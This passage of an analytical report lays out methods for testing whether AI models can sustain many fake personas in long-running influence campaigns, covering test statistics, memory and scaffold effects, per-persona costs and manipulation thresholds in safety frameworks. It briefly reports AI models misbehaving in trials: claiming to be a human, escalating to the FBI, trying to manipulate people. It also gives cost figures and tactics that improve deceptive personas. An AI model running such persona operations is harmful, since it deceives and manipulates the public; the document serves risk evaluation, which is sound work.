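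When errors cluster, the simple calculation underestimates a persona's chance of going 90 days without one. If errors come in bursts of five but still average 1 per 1,000 messages, that chance rises from 17% to 70%.

But clustering also makes tests with few personas less trustworthy. Suppose one persona in ten errs once in 100 messages and the others never do. A test with 51,000 messages from only five personas has a 59% chance of including none of the faulty ones, in which case it would find no errors.

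The evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by running 29 separately chosen personas for the full 1,800 messages each. If more than 10% of personas chosen this way would fail within 90 days, the chance that all 29 succeed is below 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, regardless of when the errors happen or whether they cluster. This takes 52,200 messages, almost the same as before, so testing each persona for less time shortens the wait but saves almost no writing. A simulation can also shorten the wait, and it keeps the conversations at full length.

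The 29 personas still need to fail independently. Anthropic warned in 2025 that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. For example, the council might cancel the bypass, and all hundred personas may go on campaigning against it. If a shared fault has a 1% chance of happening each week, it has a 12% chance of exposing the whole operation within 13 weeks. A campaign with a hundred personas provides only one observation of that risk, however many messages it contains. Showing with 95% confidence that 90% of campaigns avoid shared faults would take 29 clean campaigns, or about 5.2 million messages from busy personas. It is more practical to trigger likely faults on purpose, for example by simulating a cancelled bypass or a lost memory file, and count how many personas fail together.

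A contradiction also doesn't always lead to exposure. Suppose Marta makes one serious contradiction per 1,000 messages, people notice 5% of them, and she explains away half of those. A contradiction that is noticed and left unexplained would then occur about once in 40,000 messages, and she would have a 96% chance of getting through 90 days without one. The rates for noticing and explaining away are invented, but volunteers in the romance-scam experiment did accept a simple excuse for forgetfulness. Public posts stay online, however, so a suspicious neighbour can find a contradiction in week twelve that everyone missed in week two. The evaluator should report contradictions and exposures separately.

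### Reaching the later weeks sooner

The most obvious way to shorten a test is to compress simulated time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, in which each action moved the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten real hours, while the simulated business could operate for months. Marta's 1,800 messages would fit into a run of that length, so a test could keep all her conversations and cut only the waiting between them.

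The results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and ended with an average of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. In one run it wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, concluded that the business had failed, and eventually tried to contact the FBI. Breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's context window filled up, so a test that only checks whether a persona's history still fits in the window may miss them.

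Those models are old, but newer tests have kept the basic design. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulated year with delayed deliveries and dishonest suppliers, with scores averaged over five runs. In *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online shop, the best of eight models ended with 27.3% as much in assets as people did. But a business can recover from a bad week, so its final balance is a poor measure of how often a persona contradicts itself.

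A second shortcut is to have the model work through a huge amount of text in a single session. This tests how well it uses a long context, but it would miss the changes that some personas showed in the earlier interviews when a new session began.

The third method is to start the test partway through an existing conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, which takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's reply, and has a new model write another. The Decoder reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations. When GPT-5.4's rate of an unwanted behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Recent conversations seemed to give better forecasts than older ones, and much of the remaining error came from differences between the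 replay and the live product.

For Marta, an evaluator could run one slow campaign, save the first twelve weeks, and have every later model write week thirteen. Repeating the test would then require generating only that last week. Petersson (2026), in a talk on *Vending-Bench*, described copying a real AI-run radio station and replaying a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches. Grok 4.3 played it in over 90% of 25 trials. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did, though zero in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Petersson also said that models starting from a real history seemed less aware of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

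The weakness is that the tested model didn't write Marta's saved history. If it had, it might have made a serious error in week three that the saved history doesn't contain. Real histories are also hard to get because, as OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally can't see users' private conversations.

Statistical forecasting can estimate behaviour beyond any of these samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad response, even if it hadn't yet produced one. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the tested volume. An evaluator could do the same with the probability that Marta mentions daughters. This would help more with rare errors than with errors that appear only late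 in a long relationship, because the forecast is for a larger number of similar queries.

Slow field trials with consenting participants come closest to real use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) had people talk to the same chatbot once a week for a month and gave the chatbot the logs of their earlier chats. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* waited until the end to ask permission to collect the conversations, so that people would talk more naturally.

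Trials that last months are expensive and lose participants. At the return rate in *Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study that needed 100 people at the end would have to recruit 270. Conditions also change during a trial, which makes models harder to compare. Petersson's company replaced Gemini with GPT as the manager of a Stockholm café, and the café did better, but Gemini had managed it during the unusual publicity of the first weeks after opening.

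A field trial can still reveal failures that nobody thought to test. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop, and in the spring of 2025 it claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blue blazer and red tie. It returned to normal the next day, and Anthropic could not fully explain either change. One episode shows that the failure is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it happens.

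The table shows how each method handles three things that a real campaign would face.

| | News events | A change of model version | Memory from real contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed time | Only what the evaluator scripts | Only if the evaluator swaps the model | None, if the contacts are simulated |
| One very long session | Only what enters the session | Usually none | Only if a real person takes part |
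| Prepared history | Real up to the cut, if the history is real | One change, from the old model to the tested one | Can be real, but another model built it |
| Field trial | Real | Can happen, but makes results harder to compare | Real, with people who know about the study |

### What happens to an assistant over thousands of steps

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of very long sessions. The researchers collected 57 sessions, mostly of people programming with an AI agent, from 29 donors. The main comparison used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as running a command or editing a file. The researchers gave 23 models excerpts from 12 points in this session and asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", each in a separate copy of the conversation.

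A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences scored high, and one that simply chose Python scored low. The researchers also gave each model meaningless filler text of the same length and calculated

$$\text{drift} = \text{average score after filler} - \text{average score after the real session}$$

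Seventeen of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 barely drifted, so newer models are not reliably steadier.

Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. If Marta behaved like this, a short test would catch most of her drift. But the fictional characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested kept getting worse over a hundred rounds. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) also cites other work in which personas decayed toward an average identity as the context grew. Evaluators therefore need to measure drift both early and late.

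Ding and colleagues also studied compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to make room. Over 169 compactions, the average drift score changed by only 0.03 points, so summarising neither removed the drift nor made it noticeably worse.

The size of the drift is much less certain than its pattern. In the 57-session study of Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed on whether the average was positive or negative. Measures that didn't use a judge, such as answer length and the number of hedging phrases, do support a real change in style. The main comparison is also limited because its models read a transcript written by Claude, so most of them were continuing another model's work.

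### From a coding assistant to Marta

ContextEcho is more useful for deciding how to test Marta than for predicting how she would do. The models it tested drifted away from an assistant's manner and began to express personal tastes. Marta should have personal tastes, and the danger is that she drifts toward an assistant's manner. A model that plays people well could even get a high drift score.

Both kinds of drift may still have a common cause. Ding and colleagues suggest that recent exchanges influence a model more than its standing instructions do. If so, Marta's own recent posts might help keep her in character, as long as they still sound like her. A few weeks of bland posts could have the opposite effect. An evaluator can test this by giving the same model two prepared histories, one vivid and one bland, and comparing what it writes after each.

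A reminder of about 78 tokens (roughly a short paragraph) brought most models' scores back nearly to the maximum. Unrelated reminders in the same format also helped, though less. An operator could presumably repeat Marta's description just as easily, so drift in a test without reminders may be a poor guide to what a determined operator could achieve.

The result on compaction is the easiest to misapply, because the questions measured manner and preferences, and answers to questions such as "Who are you?" barely changed in the first place. *Stable Personas* similarly found that personas kept describing themselves in the same way while their visible behaviour faded. Neither finding shows that a summary would preserve a small fact such as the date of a neighbour's knee operation. An evaluator can test this by copying Marta's conversation just before and just after each summary and asking both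 copies about such facts from earlier weeks, including some she has mentioned only once.

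## Separating the model's part from that of its tools

When Marta forgets the date of the knee operation, her score is the same whether the software dropped the date from its summary or the model had the date in its context and ignored it.

Every score in a persona test depends on the base model, its later training and the scaffold around it. Developers make the base model by training a network to predict huge amounts of text. Later training teaches that network to follow instructions, refuse some requests and perhaps play characters. The scaffold adds memory, planning and other agents. A new release often changes both the base model and the later training, and evaluators may improve their scaffold in the meantime.

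The cause of a gain matters because different people control each possible cause. Only a few companies can train a leading base model. Far more people can retrain a downloadable one, and any competent programmer can replace its memory tool. A gain from the scaffold will probably spread quickly, and older models may benefit too.

### A grid of tests

To separate the model's effect from its scaffold's, an evaluator can test an old model and a new one with every combination of memory, planning and a coordinating agent turned on or off, which gives 16 set-ups. Running each with 1, 10 and 100 personas makes 48 combinations, or 40 if the evaluator leaves out the coordinating agent when there is only one persona. The persona descriptions, simulated neighbours, news, judge and budget stay the same throughout.

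"Without memory" needs a definition, because it could mean giving the model only Marta's description and her last few messages, or giving it her whole history with no tool to organise it. The whole history is a much stronger baseline, so both are worth testing.

The grid can't separate the effects of the base model from those of its later training, because the old and new models may differ in both. To separate them, the evaluator needs two versions of the same base model, for example from before and after training on role-play.

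### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the score is the percentage of occasions when a persona correctly uses something a neighbour told it earlier. In this example, planning and coordination are switched off, and the scores below are invented.

| Personas | Old model, no memory | Old model, memory | New model, no memory | New model, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 70 | 66 | 76 |
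| 10 | 40 | 52 | 46 | 74 |
| 100 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 58 |

With ten personas, an evaluator who compared only the old model without memory and the new model with it would see a gain of 34 points, and might credit all of it to the new model. The main effect of the model is its average gain across the two memory conditions:

$$\frac{(46 - 40) + (74 - 52)}{2} = 14$$

The main effect of memory is the average of 12 points for the old model and 28 for the new one, which is 20. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Here it is the difference between what memory adds to each model:

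$$(74 - 46) - (52 - 40) = 16$$

Of the 34 points, 6 therefore come from the new model alone, 12 from memory alone, and 16 only from combining the two.

The interaction between model and memory is 2 points with one persona and 35 with a hundred, so a test of Marta alone would miss most of what the new model can do with a good memory. With a hundred personas, the main effect of memory is 22.5 points, but this average describes neither model well, because memory adds 40 points to the new model's score and only 5 to the other's.

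Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s*, and each set-up gets *n* runs, the standard error is *s*/√*n* for a main effect and 2*s*/√*n* for this interaction. An evaluator needs four times as many runs to measure the interaction as precisely as a main effect.

### How much scaffolds matter in practice

No published study has run this grid on personas, but several have run parts of it on other work. The best controlled is *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), which tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and chance differences between runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the task most like remembering a neighbour, the scaffold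 and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

Many of the differences came from whether the agent produced an answer at all. When every scaffold led to an answer, the scores were usually close. For Marta, an evaluator should therefore count bad replies and missing replies separately.

Public leaderboards are much weaker evidence, because most models appear in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs by software-repair agents. Of the 111 models, 93 had run in only one scaffold, so the full data could hardly separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Across all the runs, the scaffold seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, its share was 14%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

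These shares depend on which models and scaffolds a study includes. Testing five similar models would make the scaffold look more important, and testing five similar scaffolds would do the same for the model. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test of scientific work, changing one model's scaffold raised the score by 11.0 points, while switching models raised it by 5.1 to 6.0.

A small average effect can also hide large individual ones. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffolds made little difference to safety scores on average, but changed one model's score on one test by as much as 47.5 points. A scaffold that barely affects Marta's consistency could still have a large effect on her memory, so each part of the capability needs its own grid.

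### Memory tools

A memory tool can make a model perform worse. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's answers to questions when it was given the whole conversation history with its answers when it was given short facts that a tool had extracted from that history.

| Test | Extracted facts | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% |
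| PersonaMem v2, on a user's personal details | 62.5% | 69.8% |

On LongMemEval, the tool reduced about 101,600 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to about 2,900, so it must have discarded many details. The loss was smaller on personal details, probably because stable facts survive this kind of compression. Such a tool might keep the fact that Marta has two sons but lose the neighbour's story about the hospital.

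How a tool finds memories may matter more than how it stores them. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them. Average accuracy on LoCoMo ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method. For any one search method, changing how conversations were stored usually changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points. Storing the original text in small chunks, which needs no model, worked best with two of the three search methods.

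Newer memory tools can produce higher accuracy than giving the model the whole history. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven tools with the same model, GPT-6 Luna. Accuracy on LoCoMo ranged from 56.2% to 89.0%, compared with 84.2% for the whole history. In the best tool, which the researchers built, the model writes its own linked notes and can look up the original messages behind them. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points when the model couldn't access the original messages and by 2.9 points when it couldn't access the notes.

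Changing the model also had a large effect. On LongMemEval, the same tool scored 76.5% with GPT-6 Luna and 90.2% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. But it hardly mattered which model had written the memory. On LoCoMo, all twelve combinations of three writing models and four answering models scored between 90.1% and 93.3%. An operator could therefore change models in week seven without losing Marta's past, at least if both models are about as capable as these.

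Ordinary questions may understate what a memory tool adds. *T-Mem* (2026) used a harder version of LoCoMo whose cues relate only indirectly to the memory. For example, a neighbour mentions stairs and Marta should think of his knee. Models with the whole history scored about 45 points lower than on the original test, while the paper's own tool dropped only 5.5. But *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) found that tools that rewrite conversations lost more of the relevant evidence as each session grew longer. The evaluator should include indirect cues and some long conversations, and try more than one tool before concluding that memory tools don't help.

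### Planning and coordination

Planning tools help some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. Without a written plan, GPT-OSS-120B gave up sooner on long browser tasks. Its median number of turns fell from 176.5 to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on the same tasks didn't change. GPT-OSS-120B also used about five times as many tokens with the plan.

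A coordinating agent adds still more overhead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measured an overhead of 58% to 515% for four kinds of agent team, relative to a single agent. A fair test has to give the single agent a similar budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and examined 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one attempt by a single agent. In 53, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

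These studies mostly use questions with a correct answer and give every agent the same information. Marta and the apprentice know different things, so they have more reason to communicate. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that teams could compete with a single agent when that agent used its context poorly, which may well happen when one model has to track a hundred histories.

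*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It simulated ten agents promoting a political candidate among forty ordinary users. In one version, the ten agents shared only a goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the last, they also held regular discussions and voted on strategy.

| Measure | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Group strategy |
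|---|---|---|---|
| Share of their reposts that promoted a teammate | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Reposts by ordinary users per post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were made them promote one another about as much as group planning did. An evaluator should therefore test a simple list of teammates before crediting a gain to an elaborate coordinating agent. Coordination also made the posts slightly more alike, which counts against distinctness. The posts were already much more alike than those of ordinary users (about 0.62), though people promoting one candidate would also repeat themselves. The study ran each version only three times and used models as the audience.

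### Model size and later training

The best evidence on model size and later training comes from research on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They measured people's opinions after a conversation on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared them with those of a control group.

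Across all models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Among the open models that the researchers gave identical later training, the gain was 1.83 points. There was no reliable trend among models with their developers' own training. The researchers assumed that two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, but the scores of these versions differed by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

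The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. For each turn, the tested model wrote at least twelve replies, and the predictor chose one. This added 2.32 points for two Llama models and made the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing.

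The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, reads the results as showing that later training and prompting matter more than size. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* also reports that telling a model to stress facts and evidence raised persuasion by 27%. AISI's conclusion fits the data, but the line between training and scaffold is less clear than the conclusion suggests. The reply predictor was software around the tested model and didn't change the model itself, so in the grid it would count as part of the scaffold.

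The advantage of the facts prompt also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same kind of prompt with newer models and 19,145 people. In their second experiment, it reduced GPT-5's effect on support for a policy from 20 to 11 percentage points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 20. Claude's rise is within the margin of error, but an earlier GPT model showed a drop similar to GPT-5's. An average over all the models would have shown almost no effect.

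Persuasion is only a partial guide to persona work, and conversations in the larger study averaged nine minutes. The methods that persuaded people may even harm a persona. With the facts prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. If Marta did that, she would sound scripted. The study also found that more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate.

There is less evidence on training models specifically for persona work, and it is more mixed. Abdulhai and colleagues trained such a model, with uneven results. Model size may matter less for short posts, since Olejnik's small models differed less from one another than the personas did.

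### What one persona costs for a month

None of these improvements would matter much to an operator who couldn't afford them. Fu and colleagues priced GPT-6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Across several models and settings, answering one question about a long conversation took between about 20,000 and 210,000 tokens, mostly because the model reread its memory several times. If one of Marta's messages takes 77,000 input tokens, as a typical answer by GPT-6 Luna did, and 500 output tokens, it costs

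$$77{,}000 \times \frac{\$1}{10^6} + 500 \times \frac{\$6}{10^6} = \$0.08$$

The table applies these prices to 30 days. The cheap and middle versions follow the core test, with three messages and one look at a feed of 20 posts each day. The cheap version also assumes that two thirds of the input repeats recent requests and costs a tenth of the normal price. The expensive version follows the harder test, with ten messages a day and a separate decision about each of 50 posts. Each decision uses 26,200 tokens, the figure *Synthius-Mem* (2026) gives for rereading a whole conversation at its 500th message.

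| | Cheap | Middle | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per message | 20,000 | 77,000 | 210,000 |
| Output tokens per message | 500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Writing messages | $1.00 | $7.20 | $68 |
| Reacting to the feed | $0.30 | $2.40 | $44 |
| Storing memories | $0.20 | $3.60 | $12 |
| **Total for one persona** | **$1.50** | **$13** | **$124** |

Running the core test's hundred personas for 13 weeks would cost about $4,000 in tokens at the middle estimate. If people wrote the same 27,300 messages at five minutes each and $20 an hour, their wages would come to $45,500. The token estimate leaves out images, accounts and human supervision, and a model with prices ten times as high would cost about $40,000. Even so, the cost of tokens is unlikely to stop a funded operator.

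The most elaborate memory isn't always worth its price. On LoCoMo, the best tool Fu and colleagues tested cost a total of $230, while one that scored 80.3% cost $6.75. Rereading a short history in full may also be cheaper than the middle estimate. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated that, with a history of 100,000 tokens, a memory store becomes cheaper than rereading after about ten turns.

Testing costs more than operating the personas, because the evaluator has to run many versions. One pass through all 40 combinations in the grid takes about 483,000 messages and costs roughly $70,000 at the middle estimate. Running the 16 set-ups three times with ten personas, for about $19,000, and then repeating only the most informative ones with a hundred personas is more practical.

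### How long a measured limit holds

A finding that a model can't keep up a hundred personas applies only to the scaffold and budget tested, and both can change while the model stays the same. If the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold, the middle estimate would drop from $13 to $1.30. An operator could then spend the savings on writing ten versions of each message and choosing the best, much as the reply predictor did in the persuasion study.

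More computing power doesn't always help. When Fu and colleagues let GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer about long histories, its score rose from 64.0 to 70.4 and its token use from 39,000 to 103,000 per question, but several models gained little or nothing on the shorter LoCoMo conversations. An evaluator can check whether a limit is likely to last as computing gets cheaper by repeating part of the test with ten times the budget. If the score barely changes, falling prices alone are unlikely to remove the limit.

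Once open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach a worrying level of capability, no company can withdraw that capability by changing its own product. Suppose the best closed model is six points below that level and its successors gain two points a month. Closed models would reach the level in three months, or in one month if a better memory tool added four points immediately. If open-weight models trail by three to seven months and benefit equally from the tool, they would reach it four to eight months from now.

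The lag also differs between abilities, so a general estimate may be wrong for personas. In tests by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, with the whole history available, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B trailed GPT-5-mini by 34 points on LongMemEval but by only 9 on personal details. Both models are now old, but the results suggest that an open-weight model might keep Marta's biography straight well before it can keep track of her neighbours. An evaluator can measure the lag for personas directly by adding the best open-weight model to the grid, with the same tools as the closed ones.

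## Which results should trigger safeguards

These tests measure how well a model runs a hundred personas, with which tools and at what price. The usual way to decide whether the results should change how the developer releases the model is to use a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Setting the threshold before testing helps, because a company with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to interpret an unclear score as below the threshold.

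### Anthropic's two tiers

Anthropic has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must run a deceptive operation from start to finish, target people systematically, and need less than 10% human oversight. It must also build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

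A model could reach Tier 1 without playing Marta, by opening accounts, scheduling posts and collecting engagement figures. Tier 2 is much closer to the capability that the earlier tests measure, because it explicitly includes relationships, and a persona that keeps contradicting itself would struggle to build any. The definition doesn't require the personas to be distinct, so fifty that all sound like Marta could still qualify if people trusted them.

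The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the campaign test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated.

The second reason is stronger. A score near the maximum doesn't suggest that a model is below a threshold unless even a perfect score would fall short of it. A perfect score would fall short here, because no score on a simulated network can show that a real neighbour trusted Marta. Anthropic said it was strengthening its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test, but it did not tie any particular safeguard to the inconclusive result.

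The September verdict applies only to Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5.2 is a stronger model with its own assessment.

A better simulation won't settle the question either, and a study that deceived people for months would be unethical. Tier 2 may therefore stay inconclusive for successive models, so a developer needs to decide in advance what to do if it does.

### Ten per cent of what?

Anthropic's 10% limit on human oversight could mean several things. Suppose a campaign takes 1,000 decisions in a week, and the operator makes 60 of them. That is 6% of the decisions. But if the operator spends five minutes on each one, while the model spends 45 seconds on each of the other 940, the operator accounts for 30% of the working time:

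$$\frac{60 \times 5}{60 \times 5 + 940 \times 0.75} = \frac{300}{1{,}005} \approx 0.30$$

The table adds two more ways to count. It assumes that people would take five minutes over each decision, and that only 20 of the 1,000 decisions, such as which argument to push or when to drop a persona, set the campaign's direction.

| Unit | Operator's part | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
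| Working time of operator and model | 5 hours | 16.75 hours | 30% |
| Hours that an all-human team would need | 5 hours | 83 hours | 6% |
| Decisions that set the direction | 12 | 20 | 60% |

Working time is a poor unit for measuring the operator's share because it makes a faster model look less autonomous. If the next model works twice as fast, the operator's share rises from 30% to 46% even though the operator does the same work.

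The comparison with an all-human team is more useful, since wages used to limit the number of personas. It still doesn't account for an operator who makes few decisions but all the important ones. An evaluator should report both figures, then run the campaign again without the operator. If the score falls from 29 points to 12, the operator's 60 decisions accounted for much of the score, whatever percentage of all decisions they were.

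The word "oversight" is also vague. An operator might read every post before it goes out and never change one. Paying someone to read limits the size of the operation, but the model still writes every post unaided. The log of human interventions should therefore record reading time separately from corrections.

Tier 1 has a similar problem, because its percentage depends on how someone divides a campaign into steps. A model that automates five steps out of twelve scores 42%. If the evaluator splits one of the automated steps into four, the model scores eight out of fifteen, or 53%, and passes the threshold even though its abilities haven't changed. Publishing the list of steps before the test would prevent this.

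### What companies and lawmakers require

Anthropic's manipulation tiers appear in only one of its two safety frameworks, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements, including California's. Its voluntary policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for manipulation. That policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the collapse of global systems. Anthropic evidently regards influence campaigns as a risk it must assess, but not as one that severe.

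Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. This threshold depends on the effect on people, whereas much of Anthropic's Tier 2 concerns how the operation runs. A model that ran a hundred unpersuasive personas without help might therefore satisfy most of Tier 2 and still be far below Google's threshold. Google's threshold might instead be met by a highly persuasive model that has no memory and fails most of Tier 2.

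OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four categories tracked in the first version. The framework now tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The reports on the false journalists and the Burke Institute come from such investigations.

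The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. Each developer defines its own risk tiers in terms of capabilities, since the code sets no numerical threshold. The tiers include at least one that the developer's model hasn't reached, and the developer allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

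California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. The law counts an incident as catastrophic only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed routes. One route is theft by false pretences by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so the law could in principle cover a huge romance scam run by these personas. The list doesn't include using the same personas to sway a town's vote.

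| Framework | Covers manipulation? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance framework (December 2025) | Yes, in two tiers | Share of the work automated, plus effects on people in Tier 2 |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy (July 2026) | No | – |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Yes | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Not since 2025 | – |
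| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Yes | The developer's own tiers, with a safety margin |
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Not as a category | Deaths, injuries or damage through listed routes |

These documents change quickly. Anthropic's voluntary policy alone went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so anyone quoting a threshold should give its date.

A test can also fail to show whether a model has reached Google's threshold. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) discuss Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models but saw no evidence that it did so more effectively. The odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled on average compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were so wide that the difference wasn't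 statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the model really was more persuasive and Google tested too few people to show it.

Their reading is plausible, though data this noisy are also compatible with little or no change. If 10% of people change their minds after talking to the older model, doubling the odds would raise that to about 18% with the newer one. A study needs about 280 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer that runs a smaller study and finds no significant difference has learned little, and shouldn't treat the result as a pass.

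### Whether manipulation needs its own threshold

The best argument against a threshold comes from OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Influence operations mostly aren't that severe. The exposed ones usually reached few people, and nobody has shown that they changed a vote. Their harm also builds up slowly, which gives developers and platforms time to step in.

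The part of the argument about remedies is weaker. If fifty false neighbours help defeat the bypass, exposing them a year later won't undo the vote or restore the road's funding. The damage to trust may last even longer, because people who learn that Marta was invented may start to doubt the real retired nurses in their groups.

A more practical objection is that nobody can measure lasting belief change, which is the outcome that matters. A threshold based on it is likely to keep producing inconclusive results, while one based only on persona skills would cover every good game and companion app. This is a strong reason to base the threshold on whether a model can run a deceptive campaign, which evaluators can measure fairly well, and to treat persuasion as supporting evidence.

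The main argument for a threshold is that without one, a company handles misuse case by case, reacting to operations it has already found. It has no fixed point at which it must test a new model, publish the result or warn platforms before release. Experience with Gemini suggests this matters, because a new model can be much more prone to manipulate people than the one before it.

A threshold for persona campaigns seems worth having if the safeguards it triggers are modest. Thresholds for biological weapons trigger expensive measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by well-funded attackers. Most of the useful safeguards against persona campaigns cost far less, so a developer can justify applying them on weaker evidence.

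### An example rule

The rule below combines the earlier tests. All its numbers are invented, and an evaluator would have to adjust them after trying the rule on several models. The tests use a helpful-only version of the model, the hundred personas from the core test and the best scaffold available.

| Evidence | Counts as reached when |
|---|---|
| Persona consistency | Serious contradictions are no more frequent than in real residents' writing |
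| Distinctness | A detector links pairs of personas at most twice as often as pairs of residents |
| Relationship maintenance | Personas use earlier contact properly at least 90% as often as people doing the same task |
| Campaign score | The model earns at least 80% of the points, and the operator works less than 10% of the hours an all-human team would need |
| Human evidence | Informed volunteers trust the personas as much as human partners, and a change of opinion on a harmless question lasts a month |

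A rule that requires all five results would often miss a capable model, though it would be the simplest. Suppose each test has a 90% chance of identifying a capable model, independently of the others. All five would then identify it only 59% of the time. Requiring the campaign score and any two of the three persona abilities would identify it 87% of the time. Requiring only two of the abilities also fits what real operators do, since several posted near-identical material and carried on regardless.

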